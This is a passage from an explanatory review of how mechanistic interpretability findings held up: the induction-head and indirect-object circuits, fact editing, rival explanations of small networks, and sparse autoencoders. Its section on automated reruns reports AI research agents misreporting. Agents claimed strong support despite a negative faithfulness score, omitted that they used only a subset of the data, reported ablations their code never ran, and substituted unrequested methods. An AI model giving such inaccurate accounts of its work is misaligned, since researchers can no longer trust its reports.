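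The timing is itself a good replication. A thousand Pythia steps is about 2 billion tokens, close to the window that Olsson and colleagues had reported for other models trained on other data. Trott also saw previous-token heads emerge at this point, and induction heads can't work without those. Theorists have since studied how induction heads form. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) proved that training in a simplified two-layer transformer stays within 19 dimensions of the weight space. In their experiments, just three of these dimensions accounted for the appearance of an induction head, and the time it took to appear grew with the square of the context length.

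### The indirect-object circuit

Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small prefers "Mary" to "John". It gets such sentences right 99.3% of the time, and the logit of the correct name is on average 3.56 higher than that of the other name. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, traced this behaviour to 26 attention heads in seven classes. Three classes do most of the work:

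1. *Duplicate token heads* act at the second "John". They attend to the first "John" and write that the name has occurred before, and where.
2. Four *S-inhibition heads* (S stands for the subject, John) act at the last word, "to". They read the information about the repeated name and alter the queries of the next group so that it attends less to "John".
3. Three *name mover heads*, also acting at "to", attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output.

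Previous-token heads and induction heads provide a second way to detect the repetition. Here the induction heads' output points to the first "John", a role they don't have in the account by Olsson and colleagues. Two *negative name movers* push against the right answer, perhaps because this limits the damage when the model is wrong. Eight *backup name movers* normally do something else but take over when the regular name movers are missing.

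To test the circuit, Wang and colleagues ablated every head outside it. They replaced each activation with its average over sentences containing three unrelated names, which removes information about who is who but keeps the information that a name comes next. The logit difference fell by 0.46, which gives the circuit's *faithfulness*:

$$\frac{F(C)}{F(M)} = \frac{3.56 - 0.46}{3.56} \approx 87\%$$

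$F(M)$ is the average logit difference for the whole model and $F(C)$ the one for the circuit.

A high score doesn't show that the circuit is complete. When Wang and colleagues tried a smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads, its logit difference was only 0.1 away from the whole model's. They therefore added a harder test, in which they removed the same heads from the circuit and the model. If the circuit contains everything the model uses, the two should still perform alike. Their full circuit passed when they removed heads at random or a whole class at a time. But when they searched for the worst case, they found sets of heads whose removal opened a gap of up to 3.09, nearly the whole logit difference, so the circuit is incomplete by their own test.

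The explanation did lead to a successful prediction. If the model relies on detecting the repeated name, repeating the other name too should cause more errors. Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", and the model's error rate rose from 0.7% to 23.4%. When the extra sentence was about John, the error rate was 0.4%. They conceded that someone could have thought of these sentences without knowing the circuit.

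#### Other settings

The 87% depends heavily on how one does the ablation. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared seven well-known studies that used ablation or patching and found that no two used quite the same procedure. They then varied the procedure for the indirect-object circuit. Taking replacement activations from individual sentences instead of an average lowered the score, and so did ablating at every position in the sentence. Ablating the connections between heads instead of whole heads raised it. Wang and colleagues had described their circuit in terms of connections at particular positions, so ablating at that level is arguably the truest test of it. That test gave a median score well over 100%, which means the isolated circuit separated the two names more strongly than the full model does.

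Even the order of the arithmetic matters. Suppose the model's logit differences on two sentences are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Averaging first and then dividing, as Wang and colleagues did, gives

$$\frac{(3+2)/2}{(4+1)/2} = 100\%$$

whereas dividing first and then averaging gives

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{3}{4}+\frac{2}{1}\right) = 137.5\%$$

The average can therefore be perfect even when the circuit matches the model on neither sentence. Miller and colleagues found this kind of spread in the real data, where a few sentences scored in the tens of thousands of percent.

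Some of the variation is legitimate because different ablations test different things. Setting activations to zero also destroys the information that a name should come next, so a circuit that passes this test has to include the components that compute it. Replacing them with their average over similar sentences keeps that information. Miller and colleagues conclude that a circuit is only defined relative to an ablation method. This limits what can be concluded from the score, but none of their experiments shows that the name movers don't copy names.

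*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) replaced the single score with formal statistical tests of whether a circuit preserves the model's behaviour, whether that behaviour is confined to the circuit, and whether the circuit contains anything unnecessary. Of six published circuits, those that programmers had built into a model by hand met the criteria, while those that researchers had discovered in trained transformers met them to varying degrees. Since the hand-built circuits passed, the others did not fall short merely because the tests were impossibly strict.

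#### Other prompts

*Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), by Nainani and colleagues, tests the indirect object identification circuit on sentences that challenge the original account, including some that repeat the indirect object two or three times. Both names are repeated in those sentences, so the rule "output the name that isn't repeated" gives no answer. GPT-2 small still reused the same core heads in the same roles, with small structural changes such as additional input connections.

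The isolated circuit behaved unexpectedly on these sentences because of an effect that Nainani and colleagues call "S2 hacking" (S2 is the second mention of the subject). The circuit, as Wang and colleagues defined it, detects repetition only at S2, so running it in isolation removes the information that the other name is also repeated. The heads have therefore generalised better than the three-step description of what they do. Wang and colleagues' own figures support this, since the model still chose correctly in more than three quarters of the sentences that repeated both names.

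#### Heads that compensate

Wang and colleagues expected the circuit to fail when they ablated all three name movers at once, but the logit difference fell by only 5% because the backup heads took over. This is a problem for ablation in general, because a component can produce most of an effect and still look unimportant if something else replaces it when it is removed.

Wang and colleagues guessed that this compensation was caused by *dropout*, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of the network so that it learns not to depend on any one of them. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath and colleagues (2023) ablated whole attention layers while a language model recalled facts, and found that a later layer often partly compensated. Compensation therefore also occurs outside the indirect-object task. It happened in models trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the general explanation,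 though it might still contribute in GPT-2.

#### Other models

Wang and colleagues took a first look at GPT-2 medium, which has about three times as many weights as GPT-2 small. A small set of heads again had most of the direct effect on the output, but some of them didn't attend to either name in the prompt, so the mechanism seemed more complicated.

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) went much further in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*. They tracked how Pythia models with between 70 million and 2.8 billion weights learned the indirect-object task and a few others, such as making verbs agree with their subjects. The abilities, and the kinds of heads that support them, emerged after similar amounts of text in models of different sizes. Within a model, some heads sometimes stopped performing a role later in training and others started performing it, while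 the overall algorithm stayed the same. The circuits therefore correspond in function and development but not in position, much like Trott's result for a simpler kind of head. However, Pythia models share their design and training data, so they are easier cases than a model from another developer would be.

### Finding a fact and editing it

A circuit or location can be correctly identified and still not support the use people make of it. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Meng and colleagues asked where a language model stores a fact such as which city the Space Needle is in. They added random noise to the model's representation of "Space Needle" so that it no longer answered "Seattle", then restored the original activations one place at a time. Restoring those in the middle MLP layers, at the last token of the name, did the most to bring back the answer.

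"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" concluded that middle layers of the model store facts, and introduced ROME, which edits a fact by rewriting the weights of one of those layers. After an edit, the model might complete sentences as if the Space Needle were in Paris, including sentences worded differently from the one used to make the edit. The success of the edits seemed to confirm that the facts were stored in those layers.

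In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase and colleagues (2023) tested whether finding where a model stores a fact shows where to edit it. If it does, edits should work best in the layers where restoring activations has the largest effect for that fact. They found almost no relationship between the size of that effect and editing success. Edits often succeeded in layers where tracing suggested the fact was not stored, and the choice of layer predicted success far better than the tracing results did. In one variant of the editing problem, the tracing results were somewhat related to success, but the choice of layer still mattered much more.

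A likely reason is that the two experiments test different things. Restoring an activation shows where information about the fact passes on its way to the output. An edit works if it adds something to the residual stream that outweighs the old answer, and edits at many layers can do that. The tracing results may be correct, but the assumption that they show where to intervene was wrong. Successful edits had hidden this problem because nobody had checked whether edits elsewhere would work too.

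### Outcomes

| Claim | Deciding evidence | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Induction heads form early in training in transformers of many sizes | Found by separate teams in different models, at similar token counts | Confirmed |
| Induction heads do most of the in-context learning in large models | They matter for the fall in loss, but little for learning from examples | Narrowed |
| The indirect-object heads keep their roles on new kinds of sentence | The same core heads did the task, with extra inputs | Confirmed |
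| GPT-2 small simply outputs the name that isn't repeated | The model often succeeds when both names are repeated | Narrowed |
| The 26 heads are everything the model uses for the task | Removing some sets of heads affects the circuit and the model very differently | Refuted |
| A faithfulness score measures the circuit alone | It also depends on the ablation and on the order of averaging | Refuted |
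| Dropout is why backup heads exist | Compensation also occurs in models trained without it | Refuted |
| The indirect-object circuit recurs in other models | In Pythia the algorithm and types of head recur, in different places | Narrowed |
| Locating a fact shows which layer to edit | Tracing results barely predict where edits succeed | Refuted |

Wang and colleagues never claimed that their circuit was complete, and their original paper showed that it wasn't. The row is there because a reader who remembers only the 87% could easily assume that it was.

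### Systematic reruns

Researchers chose to re-examine these cases partly because they are famous. Two projects from 2026 used AI agents to check many interpretability studies in the same way.

In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) present MechEvalAgent, an agent that reads a study's report, reruns its code and tests its findings on new cases. They applied it to 30 pieces of research, 20 of them produced by an AI agent. Ten of those 20 tried to replicate known results, including induction heads and the indirect-object circuit, and the other ten studied open questions, such as how a model recognises sarcasm. The remaining ten pieces were code repositories that human researchers had published with their papers, including the one for ROME.

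More than 90% of the 30 studies failed at least one check of reproducibility, and 80% failed at least one check of whether the plan, code, results and conclusions fit together. These figures make the research look worse than it was, because MechEvalAgent judged each study three times against a long checklist and counted it as failing if it failed one item in one run. The checks on code quality also penalised repetitive code, and on that item MechEvalAgent agreed with human reviewers in only 30% to 40% of cases. The human-written collections passed 78.9% of individual checklist items, the agents' replications 75.0% and their open-ended studies 75.7%.

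Failures often had mundane causes, such as missing software packages, models that wouldn't load and arrays of the wrong shape. One human-written collection lacked the code for two sets of experiments that its paper reported, and another contained a file that wouldn't open. None of the agents' 20 studies passed the check for error bars or significance tests, compared with 60% of the human-written ones.

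Some problems were more serious. In one replication, the agent reported a correlation of 0.66 without mentioning that it had used only the first 20 examples. The rerun used all of them and got 0.72. In the replication of the indirect-object circuit, the agent's circuit had a faithfulness of −4.2%, meaning it scored the wrong name slightly higher than the right one. The agent still concluded that the evidence "strongly supports" the hypothesis. *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tan, 2025), a talk on an earlier stage of the project, described agents that reported ablations their code had never run.

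The agent may have relied on a memorized version of the published result. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) quotes an answer in which GPT-5 lists the main classes of heads in the indirect-object circuit, along with head numbers it calls canonical. The answer attributes the work to Anthropic, although Wang and colleagues were at Redwood Research and UC Berkeley. If an agent has memorized the published result, its agreement with the original paper is weak evidence that the experiment worked.

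MechEvalAgent also tested whether findings generalise, but one successful example on a new model or input was enough to pass, and the agent had up to three attempts to find one. All the failures on this test were in the human-written collections, partly because their code was often tailored to one model design. Some passes showed only that early layers played a broadly similar role in another model, which the human reviewers considered insufficient. Tan said human reviewers disagree about what it means for a study to generalise. A stricter test could specify beforehand which kind of correspondence from Trott's list is expected.

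The second project, *Mechanist* (Wang, Fang et al., 2026), tested an agent system of the same name on 16 recent papers covering nine topics. The system received only each paper's claim and had to design its own experiment, which is closer to replication than rerunning old code. Human experts gave it 87.2% for its use of data, 83.3% for experimental design, 92.2% for execution and 86.5% for analysis. Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent from Anthropic, scored about 9 to 13 points lower, and an older system called AI Scientist scored 31 to 38 points lower.

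These percentages rate how well the systems carried out the experiments. A system could score well on analysis even if its result contradicted the paper, as long as it explained the discrepancy plausibly. Wang, Fang and colleagues don't report how many of the 16 claims held up, but they do explain why the weaker systems struggled. AI Scientist used up much of its budget on missing software and unusual file layouts, and many of its runs ended with only a minimal version of the experiment. Claude Code sometimes swapped the required method for a more familiar one, or used a fixed steering strength without tuning it. If one of these runs had failed to find an effect, the agent could easily have been at fault.

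We therefore can't estimate from either project what share of published interpretability findings would replicate. Bai and colleagues chose replication targets with answers that were already well documented, which probably favours robust results, and human-written studies with public code. Neither team reports choosing its papers at random, which an estimate for the whole field would require. The samples are also small. Even if 16 papers had been chosen at random and 12 of their claims had held, the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere between about 48% and 93%.

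## Rival explanations of one network and how to choose between them

An explanation can survive every replication and still be one of many that fit the network equally well. This possibility leads to a stronger argument against accumulation than a list of past failures does:

1. Many incompatible explanations fit the same network equally well.
2. The usual tests can't choose between them.
3. So when researchers move from one explanation to the next, they need not be getting closer to anything.

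The argument doesn't depend on anyone making a mistake. If it is right, careful researchers could keep exchanging one good explanation for another indefinitely.

### How many explanations fit a tiny network?

Statisticians call a quantity *identifiable* if enough data would determine its value. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to explanations. An explanation is identifiable if it is the only one that meets a fixed standard, and *non-identifiable* if an incompatible one meets it too. Two explanations of the same behaviour are incompatible if they name different algorithms, or if they place the same algorithm in different parts of the network.

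Their main example is a network that computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. One can compute XOR as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A", and the intermediate steps differ. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each, few enough for an exhaustive search of its circuits. Méloux and colleagues searched it in two ways:

- **Circuit first.** They tried every combination of neurons and connections and kept the circuits that still computed XOR perfectly, of which there were 85. Then they looked for ways to label the neurons in each circuit as logic gates. They found about 536 consistent labellings per circuit, or 45,543 in total.
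- **Algorithm first.** They took two algorithms for XOR and looked for neurons that could carry out the intermediate steps. The neurons had to pass a patching test perfectly, with every swap changing the output as the algorithm predicted. They found 159 placements that passed, including some for each algorithm.

Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit-first explanations from 38 to 910,000 and of algorithm-first explanations from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit-first explanation.

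These counts exaggerate the disagreement somewhat. Two circuits count as different even if they differ by a single connection that does nothing. XOR also has only four possible inputs, apart from a little added noise, so there are few results on which two explanations could differ. Networks that computed several logic gates at once had fewer explanations, at least up to four gates. But the problem doesn't seem to disappear in larger networks. In one that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

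### Four ways to fail, and a proposed remedy

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* separates non-identifiability from three other problems that people often lump together with it.

| Failure | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | The result depends on chance or on too little data | A circuit changes when someone repeats the search with other prompts |
| Misspecification | No explanation of the permitted kind fits well | Someone looks for one sentiment neuron in a network that spreads sentiment over hundreds |
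| Non-identifiability | Several incompatible explanations fit equally well | The XOR network |
| Mismatch | The measurement isn't about the claim | A probe reads sentiment from a random BERT, and someone concludes that BERT learned it |

Ordinary statistics can deal with estimation error, and randomised-network controls catch many mismatches. Non-identifiability is harder to deal with, and it has two sources. The first is that many models can fit the same observations. This affects probes and saliency maps, and sparse autoencoders that learn different features from the same data may have a similar problem. The second, which affects ablation and circuit research, is that a network can contain several routes that are each sufficient for the behaviour, as with the backup heads in GPT-2 small.

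The proposed remedy is to treat an explanation as a simplified model of the network and to state three things about it: which questions it should answer, what form it may take, and how to score its answers. If $q$ is a question drawn from the chosen distribution $\mu$, the error of an explanation $e$ is

$$L(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q\sim\mu}\left[D\big(\text{the network's answer to } q,\ e\text{'s answer to } q\big)\right]$$

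where $D$ measures how far apart the two answers are. For a sentence like "The film was not bad", the questions might be what happens to the verdict when someone ablates a given head, and the permitted explanations might be circuits of up to ten heads. Once researchers have fixed these choices, which explanation is best is a matter of fact. If several tie, they should report all of them instead of whichever one their method happened to find.

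When several explanations answer every question asked about a network perfectly, asking about more varied interventions can break the tie. Asking fewer questions can't, because the explanations will also answer the remaining ones perfectly. Preferring simpler explanations also helps, but sometimes the simplest candidates are mirror images of each other and therefore equally simple.

Some researchers reply that an explanation only has to answer the stated questions well, so nobody needs a single true one. Physicists use both the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian versions of mechanics, which start from different basic quantities and make identical predictions. This is a good reply to the worry about convergence, provided that each new explanation answers the old questions at least as well and some new ones besides. Lakatos set a similar condition for one theory to replace another. The reply is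 less reassuring if two explanations answer current questions equally well but disagree on later ones, so it matters whether researchers can find questions that separate the rivals. Small networks trained on arithmetic are a good place to check, since researchers can run them on every possible input.

### Adding numbers on a circle

Adding modulo $p$ means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by $p$, as people do when they work out that three hours after ten o'clock is one o'clock. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It memorised those pairs first and learned to add the others only much later, a delay known as *grokking*. They then worked out what it was doing:

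1. The network turns each number $a$ into an angle, $2\pi ka/p$, and stores the angle's sine and cosine. The whole number $k$ is a *frequency*, and the network uses several at once.
2. It combines the two angles with identities from school trigonometry, such as $\cos(\alpha+\beta)=\cos\alpha\cos\beta-\sin\alpha\sin\beta$.
3. It gives each possible answer $c$ a score, which is largest when $a+b-c$ is a multiple of $p$:

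$$\text{score}(c)=\sum_k \cos\left(\frac{2\pi k(a+b-c)}{p}\right)$$

(The network also gives each frequency its own weight, which the formula leaves out.)

Take $a=3$, $b=5$ and $p=7$. With $k=1$, each number is worth a seventh of a circle, or 51.4°, so 3 becomes 154.3° and 5 becomes 257.1°. They add up to 411.4°, which is a full turn plus 51.4°, the angle for 1. That is the right answer, since 8 leaves a remainder of 1 after division by 7. The scores are:

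| Answer $c$ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $k=1$ | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 |
| $k=2$ | −0.22 | 1.00 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 | −0.90 |
| Sum | 0.40 | 2.00 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 | −1.12 |

With one frequency, the right answer leads its neighbours by only 0.38. With two, it leads by 1.60.

The network that Nanda and colleagues studied used five frequencies, and a weighted version of the formula explained 95% of the variation in its logits. Replacing the logits with the formula's values lowered the network's loss on the test pairs. Removing the five frequencies reduced its performance to chance, while removing all the others improved it slightly.

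### Same answers, different algorithm

*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) repeated the exercise with addition modulo 59, but fixed the attention weights in one network so that it attended equally to both numbers. This removed the network's easiest way to do the multiplication that the trigonometric identities require. The network still learned to add and still placed the numbers on circles.

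They found that this network takes the midpoint between the two numbers' positions on the circle. For all pairs with the same sum, the midpoints lie on one line through the centre, so the network can find the answer by working out which line it is on. Zhong and colleagues called this the "Pizza" algorithm, because the lines cut the circle into slices, and called the earlier algorithm the "Clock". For each frequency, the Pizza score is

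$$\left|\cos\frac{\pi k(a-b)}{p}\right|\cdot\cos\frac{2\pi k(a+b-c)}{p}$$

The second factor is the Clock's score. The extra factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre of the circle.

The two algorithms give the same right answer but with different levels of confidence. Modulo 7, 3+5 and 2+6 both equal 1, and with $k=1$ the Clock gives that answer a score of 1.00 in both cases. The Pizza gives it 0.62 for 3+5 but only 0.22 for 2+6, because 2 and 6 are on nearly opposite sides of the circle and their midpoint is close to the centre.

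To test which algorithm each network used, Zhong and colleagues restricted it to one circle at a time. In the network with fixed attention, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in the logits, and the Clock formula explained 75%. That network's accuracy also fell to zero for certain differences between the two numbers, as the Pizza algorithm predicts. In an ordinary transformer, accuracy didn't depend on the difference. The tests could therefore distinguish two explanations that make the same predictions about which answer is right. But someone who knew only the Clock formula might have been satisfied with 75%, and would have had no reason to check whether accuracy depended on the difference.

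The Clock and the Pizza together left many networks unexplained. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers in the study arranged the numbers in circles, and only 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers did.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja et al., 2025) proposed a more general description that covers both algorithms. It resembles the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. Among the numbers from 0 to 90, only 10 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and of 10 when divided by 13. Each remainder rules out most of the numbers, and together they leave one. A prime modulus can't be split into smaller factors like this, but each frequency still gives higher scores to a group of answers whose angles are close together. In the worked example, the answers with positive scores are 0,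 1 and 2 for $k=1$, and 1, 4 and 5 for $k=2$, so only 1 is in both groups.

From this account they predicted that the number of frequencies a network needs should grow with the logarithm of the modulus, and their counts fitted this prediction well for Clocks, Pizzas and networks without attention. They also replaced neurons with fitted sine waves in networks up to four layers deep, and accuracy usually stayed the same.

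Each revision kept much of the previous account. Zhong and colleagues kept the circles, the frequencies and the cosine, but gave a different explanation of how the network combines the two numbers. McCracken and colleagues kept both algorithms as different ways of carrying out one plan. Their more general account isn't enough to predict which sums a damaged network will get wrong, because for that one still has to know whether the network uses the Clock or the Pizza. It also can't explain why networks with one hidden layer and no trainable embeddings use about half of all the possible numbers as frequencies instead of a handful.

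*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023), which builds on the trigonometric algorithm, points out that many different circuits can implement the same algorithm. Some of the incompatible explanations in the XOR network may describe different circuits for one algorithm, in which case researchers who disagree about the circuit could still agree about the algorithm. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) also reports the trigonometric identities in a very different kind of network, image generators that learned to add numbers shown as pictures.

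### The dispute over shuffles

There are 120 ways to reorder five cards. Doing two of these shuffles in a row always gives the same result as some single shuffle, and several teams have trained networks to predict that single shuffle from the other two. Mathematicians call a collection that works like this a *group*. The numbers modulo $p$ are also a group, so this task generalises the previous one.

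Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, argued that networks do it by multiplying matrices. One can assign each shuffle $a$ a matrix $\rho(a)$ so that multiplying matrices matches doing shuffles in a row. A candidate answer $c$ then gets the score

$$\operatorname{tr}\left(\rho(a)\,\rho(b)\,\rho(c)^{-1}\right)$$

where tr adds up the entries on the diagonal. The score is highest for the right answer. For addition modulo $p$ the matrices are rotations, and the score becomes $2\cos(2\pi k(a+b-c)/p)$, so the trigonometric algorithm is a special case. Two families of matrices explained 84.8% of the variation in their main network's logits, and Chughtai and colleagues reported that they could extract the matrix products from its hidden layer. Other training runs settled on other families.

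*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander, Yu and colleagues, 2023) used the same design and reached a different conclusion. It reports that nearly every neuron sorts shuffles into *cosets*, such as the 24 shuffles that send card 1 to position 5. The neuron adds one number from each input shuffle, and these numbers cancel if the combined shuffle belongs to the coset. With enough neurons for every pairing of card and position, the network can determine the whole combined shuffle.

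They argued that the coset account explains the earlier ablations equally well. It also explains why the logits match the traces, because the number of cosets two shuffles share correlates with the trace. But they couldn't find the matrix products in the hidden layer, except in the trivial case where the matrix is a single number. They then replaced the activation function, which sets negative totals to zero, with the absolute value. The loss fell, as it should if all that matters is whether the total is zero, whereas the matrix account gives no reason to expect a drop.

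By late 2023 the dispute looked like a clear illustration of the argument against convergence. Two careful teams had studied the same kind of network and reached different explanations, which both had supported with ablations.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found that both teams had described individual neurons correctly but had missed how the neurons work together. For five cards, the most common matrices act on a four-dimensional space, where each matrix rearranges the same five evenly spaced arrows. Each neuron corresponds to a pair of these arrows. Wu and colleagues proved that a neuron's input weights fit this description if and only if they fit both of the earlier ones.

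The new account also explains why the networks trained by Chughtai and colleagues learned one family of four-by-four matrices far more often than another family of the same size. The common family needs 5 arrows, and therefore 25 neurons, while the rare one needs 10 arrows and 100 neurons.

Wu and colleagues also repeated the coset team's interventions on a network where they knew the coset account couldn't be right. The results were qualitatively the same as before, so the usual causal tests were too weak to settle this dispute.

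### Compact proofs

To choose between the accounts, Wu and colleagues used *compact proofs*, a method from Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. One can always prove how accurate a small network is by running it on every input, which here means 14,400 pairs of shuffles. A good explanation shows which cases are alike, so it should make a shorter proof possible. The proof goes as follows:

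1. Build an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. Work out how far the right answer leads in the idealised network. If the arrows account holds, the lead is the same for every pair, so a single run is enough.
3. Calculate an upper limit on how much of that lead the real network could lose by differing from the ideal one.
4. Count the pairs for which the lead is larger than the limit. The real network must get all of these right.

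If the lead is 5 and the real network can lose at most 3 of it, the answer is certainly right. If it could lose 6, the proof can't guarantee the answer for that pair, even if the network gets it right. A bad explanation can therefore weaken the guarantee but never make it false. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) presents this as a way to score an explanation's accuracy and simplicity together, since a better explanation should give a stronger guarantee or a shorter proof.

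Wu and colleagues applied the method to 100 networks that had learned the task almost perfectly. Checking every pair took 2.20 seconds on average, while their proof took 0.75 seconds. The proof guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the networks and close to 0% for most of the rest. A proof based on the coset account guaranteed 0% for every network.

The comparison isn't entirely fair, because supporters of the arrows account wrote the proof for its rival, and they concede that a better translation might exist. The guarantee of 0% shows that the coset pattern alone, at least as they formalised it, was not enough to prove that a network works. It doesn't refute the coset account, since all the networks did have the pattern. Their proof for the arrows account also failed on some networks, and they found that many of these did deviate from the account, for example by lacking neurons for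 some pairs of arrows.

### Outcomes

| Claim | Deciding evidence | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Passing the usual causal tests singles out one explanation | Many incompatible explanations of one XOR network pass perfectly | Refuted |
| Transformers add modulo $p$ with the Clock algorithm | Some use the Pizza, and others use neither | Narrowed |
| The Clock and the Pizza are unrelated algorithms | A broader account covers both and predicts the number of frequencies | Replaced |
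| Networks combine shuffles by multiplying matrices | The arrows account keeps the matrices and shows how the neurons use them | Replaced |
| Networks combine shuffles with cosets alone | The arrows account implies the cosets and allows proofs that they don't | Replaced |
| The arrows account covers all networks that learn five-card shuffles | It gave strong guarantees for 45 of 100, and many of the others deviate from it | Narrowed |

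Someone who had relied on the coset finding in 2023 could keep it in 2024 and give up only the idea that it was the whole mechanism. Successive explanations did converge in these cases, but people don't always notice. In 2025, McCracken and colleagues wrote that the coset team had refuted the matrix account's claim to universality. They didn't cite Wu and colleagues, who had reconciled the two accounts seven months earlier.

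### Can this work for larger models?

Gross and colleagues developed compact proofs on one-layer transformers that pick the largest of a few numbers. Even there, the main obstacle was what they call "compounding structureless errors". A real network differs from any explanation in small ways that follow no pattern. The differences may largely cancel out when the network runs, but a proof has to assume the worst at every layer. If $\varepsilon_{\ell-1}$ is the largest possible error after one layer, and the next layer can magnify it by a factor of $K_\ell$ and add $\delta_\ell$ of its own, then

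$$\varepsilon_\ell \le K_\ell\,\varepsilon_{\ell-1}+\delta_\ell$$

If each layer could double the error and add 0.1, the limit on the error would be 0.1 after one layer, 0.7 after three and about 410 after GPT-2 small's twelve, which is enough to erase any realistic lead.

People have also had to write a new proof by hand for each model and task. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) gives a general recipe that could make this unnecessary. The recipe starts from a *crosscoder*, which is like a sparse autoencoder but rewrites the activations of many layers with one shared dictionary. For a story-writing model with 33 million weights, the recipe gives informative guarantees for a single MLP layer, but its errors are too large to guarantee anything about the whole model. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) instead uses existing verification software to find circuits with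 guarantees over whole ranges of inputs, but that software still can't handle state-of-the-art models.

A third option is to give up certainty and accept a small, known risk of error. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, worked out when a limited number of experiments can establish a claim about a mechanism. It depends on a quantity $D^*$, which measures how much each experiment reveals, on average, about the difference between the real mechanism and the most similar one that would make the claim false. If the acceptable risk of a false claim is $\alpha$, the average number of experiments has to be at least

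$$\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{D^*}$$

With a 5% risk and $D^*=0.01$, about 300 experiments are needed. If $D^*$ is zero, no number of experiments is enough, and the claim that tests can't choose between the explanations is right. But $D^*$ depends on which experiments are allowed. He and colleagues constructed two networks that nobody could distinguish by their inputs and outputs. Recording a single internal unit separated them at odds of 20 to 1 in about 17 trials.

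They then tested 223 claims, most of them about circuits, in seven language models with up to 7.6 billion weights, and established 220. In 89% of cases, the number of experiments fell within the range they had registered beforehand. For a simpler comparison, they used five existing versions of GPT-2 small's design that differ only in their random seed. In each version, exactly one of the 10,296 possible pairs of attention heads was enough to carry the answer in the indirect-object task. A narrow enough question can therefore have a single answer even in a real language model. But knowing which heads carry the answer doesn't settle how they compute it, which is what the disputes over addition and shuffles were about.

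## Sparse autoencoders: replaced, narrowed or dropped?

In the disputes over addition and shuffles, each new account kept most of the old one. The history of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) is messier. They became the most fashionable method in mechanistic interpretability in 2024, but within a few months in early 2025, several prominent researchers lost much of their enthusiasm for them. The evidence differs for each claim made about SAEs, so we need to take the claims one at a time to find out whether researchers replaced the method or dropped it.

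### How an SAE works

An SAE takes the activations $x$ from one place in a model, such as the residual stream after a certain layer. Its *encoder* turns them into a much longer list $z$, the sparse code, and its *decoder* tries to rebuild the original activations from that code:

$$z = f(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The function $f$ sets negative values to zero, so the entries of $z$ are never negative. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is one item in the dictionary, and the matching entry of $z$ is how strongly that item is active. Training minimises

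$$\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda\lVert z\rVert_1\right]$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes the sum of the entries of $z$, which pushes most of them to zero, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Without it, an SAE could copy the activations, since $z$ has more entries than they do. For Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model with 2,304 numbers per token, a typical SAE has 73,728 dictionary items. Many newer designs limit the number of active items directly. TopK, for example, keeps only the $k$ largest entries.

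Suppose the activations are just two numbers, $(3, 4)$, and the dictionary contains $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$. The first two items can rebuild the activations with coefficients 3 and 4, at a penalty of $7\lambda$. The third can do it alone with a coefficient of 5, at a penalty of $5\lambda$, so training favours the third. But perhaps the model uses the first direction for "film review" and the second for "criticism", and the two often occur together. The SAE would then have merged two features that the model represents separately. This can happen because the loss rewards a short description of the activations, regardless of how the model uses them afterwards.

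### Four claims

*Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), by Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic, introduced many researchers to the method by applying it to a one-layer transformer. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton and colleagues applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, with up to about 34 million dictionary items. They found items for the Golden Gate Bridge, errors in code and sycophantic praise. Many items responded to the same concept in several languages, and some to pictures as well as text. When the researchers raised an item for "transit infrastructure" to five times its usual maximum and asked the model for the best way to get to a shop down the street, its answer changed from "Walk" to "Walk across the bridge". Anthropic also let the public talk to a version of Claude that kept bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge.

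People hoped for four things from SAEs:

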